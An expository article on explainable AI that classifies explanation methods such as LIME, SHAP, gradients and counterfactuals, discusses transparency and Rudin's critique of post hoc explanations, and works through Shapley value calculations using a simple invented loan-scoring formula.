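# Taxonomies of explainable AI methods and the history of transparency in AI development

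## Opaque models and the methods that explain them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to show people why an AI system produces the outputs it does. It is needed because engineers rarely write the rules that most modern systems use for tasks such as reading an X-ray or scoring a loan application. Instead, they run a procedure that derives the rules from examples, and the result is often mathematics that the engineers themselves cannot follow. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining these systems, and dozens of surveys have tried to classify them. The field is older than the systems it now deals with. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) traces the field's name back about half a century, to rule-based programs known as expert systems, and describes the present work as a second wave.

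### What a model is, and why some are hard to follow

A model is a function: it takes an input and returns an output, such as a score, a label or a stretch of text. The separate pieces of information in the input are its features. Take an invented lender who looks at only two features of each applicant. I is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 otherwise; D is 1 if the applicant has low debt and 0 otherwise. The lender computes

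score = 40I + 20D + 30ID

and approves anyone who scores 60 or more. Applicant A has a steady income but not low debt (I = 1, D = 0), scores 40 and gets a refusal. Applicant B has both, scores 40 + 20 + 30 = 90 and gets the loan. The last term, 30ID, is an interaction, which adds points only when both features are 1. Low debt is therefore worth 20 points to someone without a steady income and 50 points to someone with one. That small complication matters to every method that tries to give each feature a number of its own.

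A loan officer might have picked the 40, the 20 and the 30 by hand, but today such numbers more often come from training. Training starts from records, such as a list of past borrowers and whether each of them repaid. The engineer fixes the shape of the formula but leaves its numbers, called parameters, open. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters, usually in many small steps, to bring the formula's outputs closer to the records. This procedure doesn't require the final numbers to make sense to anybody.

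With three parameters this hardly matters, since anyone can read the result. A neural network, however, consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (replacing negative values with zero, for instance) and passes the result to the next layer. A single unit is about as easy to follow as the lender's formula. But *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) already described networks with millions of interdependent variables, and the large language models of 2026 are far bigger. Interactions occur throughout such networks. The effect of one pixel on the output depends on thousands of other pixels, much as the effect of low debt in the lender's formula depends on income.

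Opaque models are hard to understand partly because they are large and partly because their numbers have no names. The lender's I stands for something a person recognises, but an image model works on pixel values, and its activations (the numbers its units produce) have no labels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem mathematically. It treats the model's state as a point in a vector space whose axes are input features and activations, and human understanding as a second space whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is then a function from the first space to the second. The function need not be perfect, and it will never cover every concept that people have.

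The same lender could instead use a short rule list: if the applicant has no steady income, refuse; otherwise, if debt is not low, refuse; otherwise, approve. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls such a chain of if-then-else statements a decision list, and a short weighted sum with whole-number weights a scoring system. The lender's formula is a scoring system if "has both" counts as a third item. A person can keep the whole decision list in mind, apply it without a computer and identify the rule that led to applicant A's refusal.

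However, the list is readable partly because it is short, not only because of the type of model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a weighted sum, no user can be expected to understand why the model made a prediction, even if every weight is visible. Similarly, *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) notes that a very large tree of yes-or-no questions may be too hard to understand as a whole, even though the path to any single answer is easy to trace.

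A model can also be a black box for reasons other than complexity. In the 2016 article *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell distinguishes complexity from deliberate secrecy by companies or states, and from many people's lack of the technical training to read code. The lender's formula fits on one line but is still opaque to applicant A if the lender keeps it secret. Publishing the formula would solve that problem, but publication would do little to explain a neural network, whose developers can look up every parameter and still not understand how it produces its outputs.

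The standard reason for using opaque models is accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often complex ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Liao and Varshney agree that this is true for many tasks, but not all. They add that people also use opaque models because they often take less human effort to set up and ready-made ones are easy to get.

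### Who wants explanations

Developers want explanations because a bad model can still get a good test score. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would be useless anywhere else.

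People who work with a model's outputs, such as loan officers or doctors using a program that estimates patients' risks, need to know when to overrule them. People affected by the model's decisions have other concerns. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for someone in applicant A's position: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that the lender can meet all three aims without revealing the model's internal logic.

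The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the provider of a high-risk system (roughly, whoever develops it or sells it under their own name) and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Providers must make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee it and must inform individuals when a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, examined how these duties apply to a program that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care. They found that the Act concentrates on providers and deployers and offers little to the clinician who uses the program.

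These groups can want incompatible things. Regulators and auditors tend to ask for formal, accountable documentation. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), this may conflict with the simplicity that end users look for and the efficiency that developers want. A single person's needs can also change. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model when first learning to use it, and later wants the reasons for one patient's score. Listing the audiences therefore helps, but it does not determine which explanation each person should get.

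In practice, builders seem to use explanation methods mainly for their own purposes. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of these methods. Twenty wanted to increase trust, twenty wanted to understand patterns in data and eighteen wanted to debug a model (they could choose several goals). Three mentioned compliance with regulations. The gap is wide, though the sample is small and probably skewed towards people who like these tools.

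### Methods and the questions they answer

There is no agreed definition of an explanation, as Moshkovitz and colleagues complain. Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as words or pictures that convey how the parts of an input relate to the model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee define it as a simpler model that approximates the original, and add that a simple model is its own best explanation. Wachter and colleagues describe how a decision depends on facts in the outside world, instead of following the usual practice of describing the algorithm's inner logic. All of these fit a loose definition of an explanation as information about a model that helps someone understand why it gives its outputs.

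Six methods recur in the surveys, including decision trees, LIME and SHAP. A decision tree is a model in which each branching point tests a condition and each end point gives a prediction. It can be used on its own or as a readable approximation of an opaque model. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many small variations of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model for inputs close to the original. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, assigns each feature of one input a share of the credit for the output, using a rule from cooperative game theory.

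Gradient methods use a neural network's internals to compute how sensitive its output is to a tiny change in each input feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did this for image pixels in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, using a single backward pass through the network, and displayed the result as a saliency map, an image showing which pixels matter. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), measures how consistently a concept, such as stripes, pushes a network towards an output, such as "zebra". The user defines the concept by supplying example pictures.

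All six aim to make a model understandable, but the lender example shows that they answer different questions.

| Method | Question | Answer for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | How does the lender treat applicants in general? | No steady income: refuse. Steady income but not low debt: refuse. Both: approve. |
| SHAP | How much of A's score is due to each feature, compared with an applicant who has neither? | Income 40, low debt 0 |
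| Gradient | How steeply does the score rise with each feature, starting from A? | Income 40, low debt 50 |
| LIME | Which simple formula imitates the score near A? | 40I + 50D |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have got A the loan? | Low debt, which brings the score to 90 |
| TCAV | How much does a concept of the user's choosing matter to a whole class of outputs? | None: the formula has no internal activations to test |

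Look at low debt. SHAP gives it 0 and the gradient gives it 50, and both are right. Applicant A does not have low debt, so low debt cannot have earned A any points; if A did have it, the score would go up by 50. Someone who wants to know where the 40 points came from should look at the first number, and someone who wants to know what to work on should look at the second. (The gradient takes a small liberty here, because it treats I and D as quantities that can vary smoothly between 0 and 1.)

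LIME's formula in the table is fitted to A and the two kinds of applicant who differ from A in only one feature. It matches the lender's formula exactly for those three, but for someone with low debt and no steady income it gives 50 where the lender's formula gives 20, because LIME imitates the model only near one case. The decision tree reproduces every approval and refusal but omits the scores, so a refused applicant could not learn from it how close the decision was.

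TCAV is no help with the lender's formula, which has no layers to probe and whose inputs are already concepts that people understand. If the lender replaced the formula with a neural network that read scanned bank statements, an auditor could collect examples of a concept such as irregular wages. The auditor could then test whether that concept pushes the network towards refusals across all applicants, which a list of pixel weights would not show directly.

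When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) faults much explanation research for leaving that alternative unstated. Applicant A's question, "Why was I refused?", means "Why was I refused instead of approved?", and a counterfactual comes much closer to answering that than SHAP does.

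Designers of AI products regularly run into the gap. *Questioning the AI* (2020) reports interviews with 20 of them about 16 applications and presents a resulting list of more than 50 user questions in nine categories, including why, why not, what if and how to get a different result. One designer described a sales model for which LIME would give a garment's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, and asked, "but would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" LIME can estimate the effect of removing the boot cut, but that estimate doesn't show what the model would predict if a skinny cut replaced it.

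There is some experimental evidence that the choice of explanation affects people's judgements. Liao and Varshney report a study in which participants used four types of explanation to judge the fairness of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. One type, which showed how a defendant would have had to differ to get a low-risk prediction, was better at revealing unequal treatment of similar individuals than the two types that described the model as a whole.

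### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy of explainable AI sorts the field's many methods into kinds. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method. The 34 people they surveyed named 40 different methods between them. Literature surveys of the field have also multiplied, and Speith counted six papers with a taxonomy from 2021 alone.

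The most obvious use of a taxonomy is to find a suitable method. A lender who wants to give refused applicants something to act on, for example, can go straight to the counterfactual methods. A taxonomy also helps with comparison, because asking which of two methods is more accurate makes sense only if they are meant to do the same task. SHAP's 0 and the gradient's 50 measure different things, and a good taxonomy would show that before anyone tried to compare them.

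Taxonomies are probably most useful in practice for choosing a method. Eight of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents said they had not known which method to choose. About half had based their choice on ease of implementation or good documentation, nearly as many on popularity, and fewer than a third on rigorous research. Speith suggests linking a taxonomy's categories to a series of plain questions that would lead a newcomer to a suitable type of method.

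Taxonomies come in two forms. One is a tree of exclusive classes, like the classification of animals, in which each method belongs to only one branch at each fork. The other is a set of dimensions, each of which is a question that applies to every method, such as "does it explain one output or the whole model?" A method's classification is then the list of answers for it.

The tree is easier to draw and to remember, and it works as long as the classes at each fork are based on the same criterion. Often they are not. Several surveys that Speith reviewed put four classes side by side: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation (of a single output). LIME fits all four. It builds a simplified model that yields weights for features, software can show those weights as a picture, and the explanation concerns one prediction. Different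 surveys have therefore put LIME under different headings, and a newcomer who reads two of them could easily mistake this for a disagreement about how LIME works.

Classifying methods along several dimensions avoids the problem by treating each question separately. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) use three dimensions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of methods for AI that reads tissue slides. Stage is whether the explanation is part of the model's own computation or comes from a separate procedure afterwards. Type is whether the method needs the internals of a particular kind of model. Scope is whether the explanation covers one case or the model's behaviour in general. They call the dimensions independent, meaning that a method's place on one does not determine its place on the others. Each dimension has two options, so there are eight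 possible combinations.

The distinctions can be independent in this sense even if most methods share one combination. The same review notes that most methods in pathology use a separate procedure that works for one kind of model and explains one case. This reflects what researchers have built so far and does not rule out the other combinations. Speith sees an exception to this independence. In his account, the question about model internals arises only for explanations that come from a separate procedure, because a model that people can read directly needs no added method. If he is right, two of the eight combinations disappear.

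Classifying methods by dimensions also has drawbacks. The categories within one dimension may overlap. LIME, for example, produces both a simplified model and a set of feature weights. It is also always possible to add another dimension. One proposal that Speith discusses has more than 30, which would allow over a billion combinations even if each had only two categories. A scheme that large describes each method well but no longer gives an overview of the field.

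Most authors classify explanation methods using a handful of distinctions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sorts methods by scope, dependence on the model, type of explanation and timing. *GFGE* (October 2026) finds the literature still organised around a few distinctions, though more detailed schemes also cover a method's mechanism, the access it needs and the people it serves. Its first distinction is between models that people can understand directly and models that need an explanation afterwards.

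## Models interpretable by design and models explained afterwards

Authors often use the word "transparent" for models that people can understand directly. This is confusing because the word has two meanings in this field.

### Intelligibility and disclosure

Transparency can mean intelligibility, where people can understand how a model works, or disclosure, where the developer publishes facts about the model, such as its data, size, code or weights. A developer could put every weight of a neural network online, letting anyone download it, run it and check its arithmetic, yet nobody could say why it refused a particular applicant. Speith uses a case like this to argue against calling understandable models "transparent". He prefers "ante-hoc explainable", partly because readers outside computer science are likely to take "transparent" to mean understandable.

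US courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again after release, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, infers from the documentation that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company published it. She adds that a company that wants to keep its formula secret has a reason to add more inputs, because outsiders can easily reconstruct a formula with only a few.

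"Transparency" currently has two meanings. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as a human-level understanding of a model's inner workings. Innani and colleagues use the word only for disclosure, meaning whether outsiders have enough information to scrutinise, reproduce and monitor a system. A hospital could therefore buy software that fully meets the second definition even though no one understands how its model works.

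Burrell identifies three sources of opacity: secrecy, inability to read code, and complexity. Disclosure removes only secrecy. People who cannot read code need training or a plainer account, and most explanation methods are meant to deal with complexity.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, borrow a further distinction from Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters. Inference opacity means that they cannot say why the model turns a given input into a given output. One can occur without the other. For example, nobody may be able to predict which three numbers the lender's training procedure will produce, but anyone can read the resulting formula.

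### Lipton's notions of transparency

Lipton (2016) divides intelligibility into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the most influential attempt to define the concept.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks the disagreement can only span a few orders of magnitude, given how limited human cognition is. No type of model is inherently interpretable by this test, because a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

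A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. This rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Even an intuitive weight should be interpreted with some caution. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

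Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning.

Linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs elaborate hand-made features, and it then loses decomposability. The network usually takes raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something to people.

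Later surveys kept Lipton's terms but changed their meaning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges them as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's own definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. If the lender renamed steady income "feature 17" and low debt "feature 32", applicant A could still compute the score by hand but would not know what the features meant.

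The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has changed even more. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* applies the term to the procedure by which the finished model produces an output. Its example is a model that finds the most similar known case and copies that case's label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise requires that the mathematical process from input to output be fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, this would include a neural network with public weights, which brings disclosure back into a definition of intelligibility.

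Lipton contrasts all three notions with post hoc interpretability, which means getting useful information out of a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. Examples include written justifications, saliency maps and lists of similar past cases. People explain their own decisions in roughly this way, since the process that produces a decision may differ from the one that produces the explanation. Lipton warns that the contrast isn't absolute, because some post hoc techniques try to find out what a model's parameters mean, which is a question about transparency.

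### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Lipton uses "interpretability" both for models that are interpretable by design and for models explained afterwards. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) does the same, adopting a common definition of the word as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. It also cites a 2017 House of Lords review of AI, whose expert witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably.

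Rudin uses "interpretable" for a model whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or fits what experts know about the domain, and "explainable machine learning" for adding a second model to account for an opaque one. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, make the same distinction in their 2026 position paper. They describe interpretable models as "glass-box" models with explicit decision logic and human-scale complexity, and they use "explainability" for post hoc methods. However, when they searched for papers on explainability, they had to include the keyword "interpretability" because many researchers use it for post hoc work. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, analyses the internal computations of trained networks. Himabindu Lakkaraju is an author of both this paper and the 2024 paper that merges the terms.

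Innani and colleagues use another definition, under which a model is interpretable if a pathologist can understand either its structure or its direct output. A deep network that outlines every cell nucleus on a slide qualifies, because a pathologist can see whether the outlines are right. The same network would be a black box by Rudin's definition. None of these usages is wrong, but a claim that a model is "interpretable" is unclear unless its author says which one applies.

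### The stage dimension

Surveys usually use the term "stage" for the distinction between ante hoc (or intrinsic) and post hoc. A model is ante hoc, or interpretable by design, if its builders made it so that people can follow it without a separate explanation method. An explanation is post hoc if a separate procedure produces it from a model that is already trained. Because "ante hoc" strictly describes a model and "post hoc" describes an explanation, both can apply in one case, such as when someone runs SHAP on a small decision tree.

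These definitions combine three tests. Innani and colleagues ask where the explanation comes from. Madsen and colleagues consider intent, defining the post hoc approach as building a model without regard for explanation and explaining it later. The third test is whether a person can follow the result. The lender's formula passes all three tests for an interpretable model and LIME applied to an ordinary image network fails them all, but harder cases pass some and fail others.

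A decision tree that asks 12 yes-or-no questions on every path has 4,095 branching points. For such cases, Lipton suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to reach a single output. This tree is too large to meet the first, but it meets the second because each output takes only 12 questions. Developers can avoid the problem by limiting the depth of their trees, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does.

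Even a short path can be a poor explanation. Suppose the lender's decision tree tests income first and debt second, and refuses applicant A, who has a steady income but whose debt is not low. The lender refuses everyone whose debt is not low, so A's income made no difference, yet the path lists it among the grounds for refusal. Izza and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large. For example, if approval requires ten conditions, any tree for that rule has a path on which an applicant passes nine tests and fails the last, although that one failure guarantees the refusal. Izza and Marques-Silva also found redundant paths throughout trees built by different learning algorithms and in many published trees.

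*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) concludes that decision trees should not serve as explanations and need explaining themselves. It also grants that a redundant explanation is still correct. Its criticism therefore seems only to narrow the claim for trees, whose paths are correct explanations, though a separate procedure can often produce shorter and better ones.

**Generalized additive models.** These compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results:

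score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each function may be a complicated curve, so a person may not be able to calculate a score mentally, but they can plot each curve to see how that feature affects the total. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives this kind of model as an example that mostly meets Lipton's standard of decomposability. But a sum of separate functions cannot express the interaction in the lender's formula. It could reproduce every approval and refusal (for example, with 40I + 30D and the same pass mark of 60) but not the scores. Some versions add terms for selected pairs of features, which restores the interaction but gives people more to read.

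Attention is a component of many neural networks that assigns a weight to each of several internal representations before combining them. A model that reads text typically has one representation per word or word fragment, and people often read the weights as the importance of the words. Innani and colleagues class attention as intrinsic because the network computes the weights while producing its output. Madsen and colleagues agree that the weighted sum is interpretable, but point out that in the classic design a black-box network produces the representations and can move information between them. In the phrase "not good", for example, the representation at "good" may already include the effect of "not", so a large weight there shows that the network used that representation but not which word mattered. Attention weights are therefore an ante hoc explanation of the weighted sum, but reading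 them as the importance of words assumes that each representation mainly reflects its own word, which may not be true.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people recognise, then uses them to produce its final output. If the lender trained a network to predict I and D from scanned bank statements and fed both into the formula, the last step would be as clear as before. An applicant could see that the refusal came from D = 0, but not why the network predicted that value. Madsen and colleagues point out more generally that many supposedly interpretable networks constrain only one part of the model and leave the rest opaque. TCAV also uses human concepts, but it looks for them in a network that is already trained, so it is post hoc.

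Developers sometimes replace certain layers of a network with simpler ones to make it easier to explain. According to Speith, this may make the network interpretable by itself or only improve the explanations that other methods give. In the second case the approach is partly post hoc, because a separate procedure still produces the explanation but the developers changed the model to support it. Madsen and colleagues describe newer approaches that also mix interpretable design with post hoc explanation, such as training a model so that explanations of it become more accurate, and argue that the field should stop treating those two categories as the only options.

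Asking about origin and intent separately gives these cases clearer places.

| | The model's own computation supplies the explanation | A separate procedure supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers planned for explanation | Scoring systems, generalized additive models, concept bottleneck models | Networks altered so that other methods explain them better |
| Developers did not | Attention weights in a network built for accuracy | LIME or SHAP on an ordinary network |

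The table doesn't show whether anyone can understand the explanation, which depends on size and audience as well as stage. It also doesn't show which options are available in practice. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that post hoc methods are the only choice for an old or inaccessible system.

### Rudin's argument that post hoc explanations must be wrong

In a 2019 paper, Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions when they have a choice. She also disputes that such models are less accurate, but the paper's best-known argument is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does.

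1. An explanation of an opaque model is a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of its behaviour.
2. If the explanation were completely faithful to what the original computes, it would equal the original.
3. Nobody would then need the original, which would have been interpretable all along.
4. People want post hoc explanations for models that are not interpretable.
5. The explanation must therefore differ from the original, and may misrepresent it for some inputs.
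6. Users who cannot tell when the explanation is wrong cannot trust it, and so cannot trust the original either.

Rudin leaves step 4 implicit, but the conclusion needs it. For example, the lender's decision list matches the formula on every approval and refusal and is easier to read. Steps 2 and 3 only imply that a lender who cares solely about decisions could replace the formula with the list, which is the outcome Rudin wants.

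Step 1 is more doubtful. It fits surrogate models, which imitate an opaque model with a simple one, but other post hoc explanations can leave out most of a model and still accurately answer the question someone asked. For example, "You would have got the loan if your debt had been low" is a counterfactual explanation of applicant A's refusal. It reproduces almost none of the lender's formula, but it is exactly true, and anyone with access to the formula can check it by running the formula again with low debt.

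This reply also works for some surrogates. LIME's formula for applicant A, 40I + 50D, is right about A and about both ways of changing one of A's features. It is wrong about someone with low debt and no steady income, as step 5 predicts, but A did not ask about that person. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly treats local explanations as tools in their own right, which can expose details that an account of the whole model would miss. However, a local explanation can mislead if someone reuses it for a different applicant. Lipton warns that for saliency maps, changing even a single pixel may produce a very different map.

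Rudin accepts partial explanations when they come from an interpretable model. She describes a credit model with hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades". A refused client needs to see only one ground that applies, and it fully accounts for the decision. So her objection must be to explanations that approximate the model, not to those that show only part of the model itself.

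Her objection to counterfactuals, by contrast, is that the lender does not know which change would be easiest for a particular applicant. One may find it easier to save money, and another to get a better-paid job. This is a good reason to think that a single counterfactual may be insufficient advice, but it doesn't make the counterfactual an inaccurate account of the model.

Rudin argues that if an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. But users who can run both models can at least check whether they agree on a given case. Rudin has a much stronger argument about a worse problem, which is that an explanation model could predict the original's scores well and still rely on a feature the original never uses. For example, ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending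 on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Saliency maps have a different weakness, which is that they can't explain why a network assigned one label rather than another, even though they may correctly show which parts of the image it used. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map explaining "transverse flute". Rudin and David Carlson nevertheless concede in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) that these maps are sometimes useful, for instance when they reveal that a network misclassified an object because it used a completely different part of the image.

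Some philosophers reject the demand for complete faithfulness. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) observes that science has never required it. Physicists still use the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they did not attract one another. Sullivan wants to separate useful idealizations like this one from deceptive explanations. That seems right, but it puts the burden on whoever supplies the explanation, because users of a post hoc explanation often don't know when it fails, whereas physicists know roughly when the gas law does.

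Hatherley and colleagues defend such explanations by their effects. They cite a 2024 study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to a changed input. But they also report an experiment in which uninformative explanations produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones, and another in which people and AI together did worse with explanations than without. The prediction study is the most relevant to Rudin's argument, because it tested whether people had learned something true about the model. Better diagnoses could have other causes, such as radiologists taking a second look.

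Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can only suggest hypotheses about the thing it models, which then need outside evidence. For example, an explanation can show that the lender's formula gives higher scores to applicants with low debt. Showing that low debt makes people repay would take other evidence, even if the formula were interpretable by design.

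The two sides have moved closer together since 2019. In their position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to build large language models that way, and that post hoc methods are often the only ones available for them. They ask that an explanation be verifiably consistent with the model or with the specific behaviour it targets. Applicant A's counterfactual meets that standard once someone checks it by rerunning the formula. ProPublica's linear model would meet it as an account of how COMPAS scores vary with race, but not as an account of what COMPAS computes, which outsiders cannot check while the formula is secret.

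## How explanations are computed

Many post hoc methods produce feature attributions, which are lists of numbers saying how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Different methods can compute different numbers for the same output. For example, applicant B scores 90 under the lender's formula, 40I + 20D + 30ID. Income alone accounts for 40 of those points and low debt alone for 20. B gets the last 30 only for having both, so there is no obvious way to divide them between income and low debt.

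### Removing features

One way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove the feature and see how far the output falls. Few models can run with part of the input missing, so most methods substitute a neutral value. Together, these values form a baseline. For the lender, the baseline can be an applicant who has neither a steady income nor low debt and scores 0.

Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and all the others take the baseline's. If N is the set of all features, then removing feature i gives it the attribution

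aᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

For B, income gets 90 − 20 = 70 and debt gets 90 − 40 = 50. Each number is the amount B would lose without that feature, but they add up to 120 because both include the 30 points of interaction. Adding one feature at a time to the baseline instead gives 40 and 20, which leaves the interaction out.

For images, occlusion covers one patch at a time, while other methods blur the patch. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out that blurring doesn't hide large objects such as mountains. The network may then still be using what the method was supposed to remove.

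### Shapley values

Suppose B's features arrive one at a time, starting from the baseline. If income comes first, it adds 40 points and debt then adds 50. If debt comes first, it adds 20 and income then adds 70. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders, so income gets (40 + 70)/2 = 55 and debt gets (50 + 20)/2 = 35. These do add up to 90. For d features the formula is

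φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is what i adds when the features in S are already present.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties:

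- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always add the same amount get the same attribution.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two other scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof, which is easy to follow in the lender example. Debt doesn't affect the term 40I, so income must get all 40 points. Likewise, debt must get all 20 points from 20D. The two features play identical roles in 30ID, so each gets 15. The totals are 55 for income and 35 for debt. Any set of values v(S) breaks down into similar terms, each of which counts only when every feature in a particular group is present, so the four properties always determine a single attribution.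 However, the even split of the 30 interaction points comes from the symmetry property, which is a convention about fairness, and not from anything in the lender's business.

SHAP applies this rule to models, which is how applicant A got 40 for income and 0 for debt. The main practical difficulty is the amount of computation, since d features have 2ᵈ possible sets. Twenty features have about a million, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more than twenty features. Software therefore usually samples the orders or sets, although some kinds of model allow faster exact calculation.

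A single baseline is also rather arbitrary, so SHAP normally averages over many people in the data. There are two ways to do this:

interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) among people with X_S = x_S

Here f is the model, x is the applicant, x_S is the applicant's values for the features in S, and X is a person drawn from the data. The interventional version keeps the applicant's values for S and takes the other features from randomly drawn people, even if the combination makes no sense. The conditional version averages only over people who share the applicant's values for S.

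The choice between the interventional and conditional versions can affect whether a feature gets any credit at all. Among applicants whose debt is not low, the score is 40I. Suppose half of them have a steady income, and the same half own their homes. The lender records home ownership, but the formula ignores it. The average score is 20. Applicant A, a homeowner, scores 40, which leaves 20 points to explain. The interventional version gives all 20 to income. The conditional version gives 10 each to income and home ownership, because knowing either fact is enough to predict A's score.

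Researchers disagree about which version is better. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues, writing about risk management, object that the interventional version tests the model on people who don't exist, such as homeowners without a steady income. For an applicant who wants to know what the lender's formula does, the interventional answer seems clearly right, since home ownership cannot change the score. The interventional version is less safe for an opaque model, which may give strange results for combinations of features that never occurred in its training data. Covert and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version, but the SHAP software uses the interventional one by default, so "the SHAP value" of a feature can mean either.

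### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient with respect to feature i, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. For the lender, it is 40 + 30D for income and 20 + 30I for debt, which gives 40 and 50 for applicant A and 70 and 50 for applicant B. A's debt gradient of 50 reflects a possible gain, unlike A's Shapley value of 0 for debt, which reflects only points already earned.

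A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. For A, this gives 40 and 0, which are the Shapley values again, but for B it gives 70 and 50. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added, because gradients in deep networks can change erratically between nearly identical inputs.

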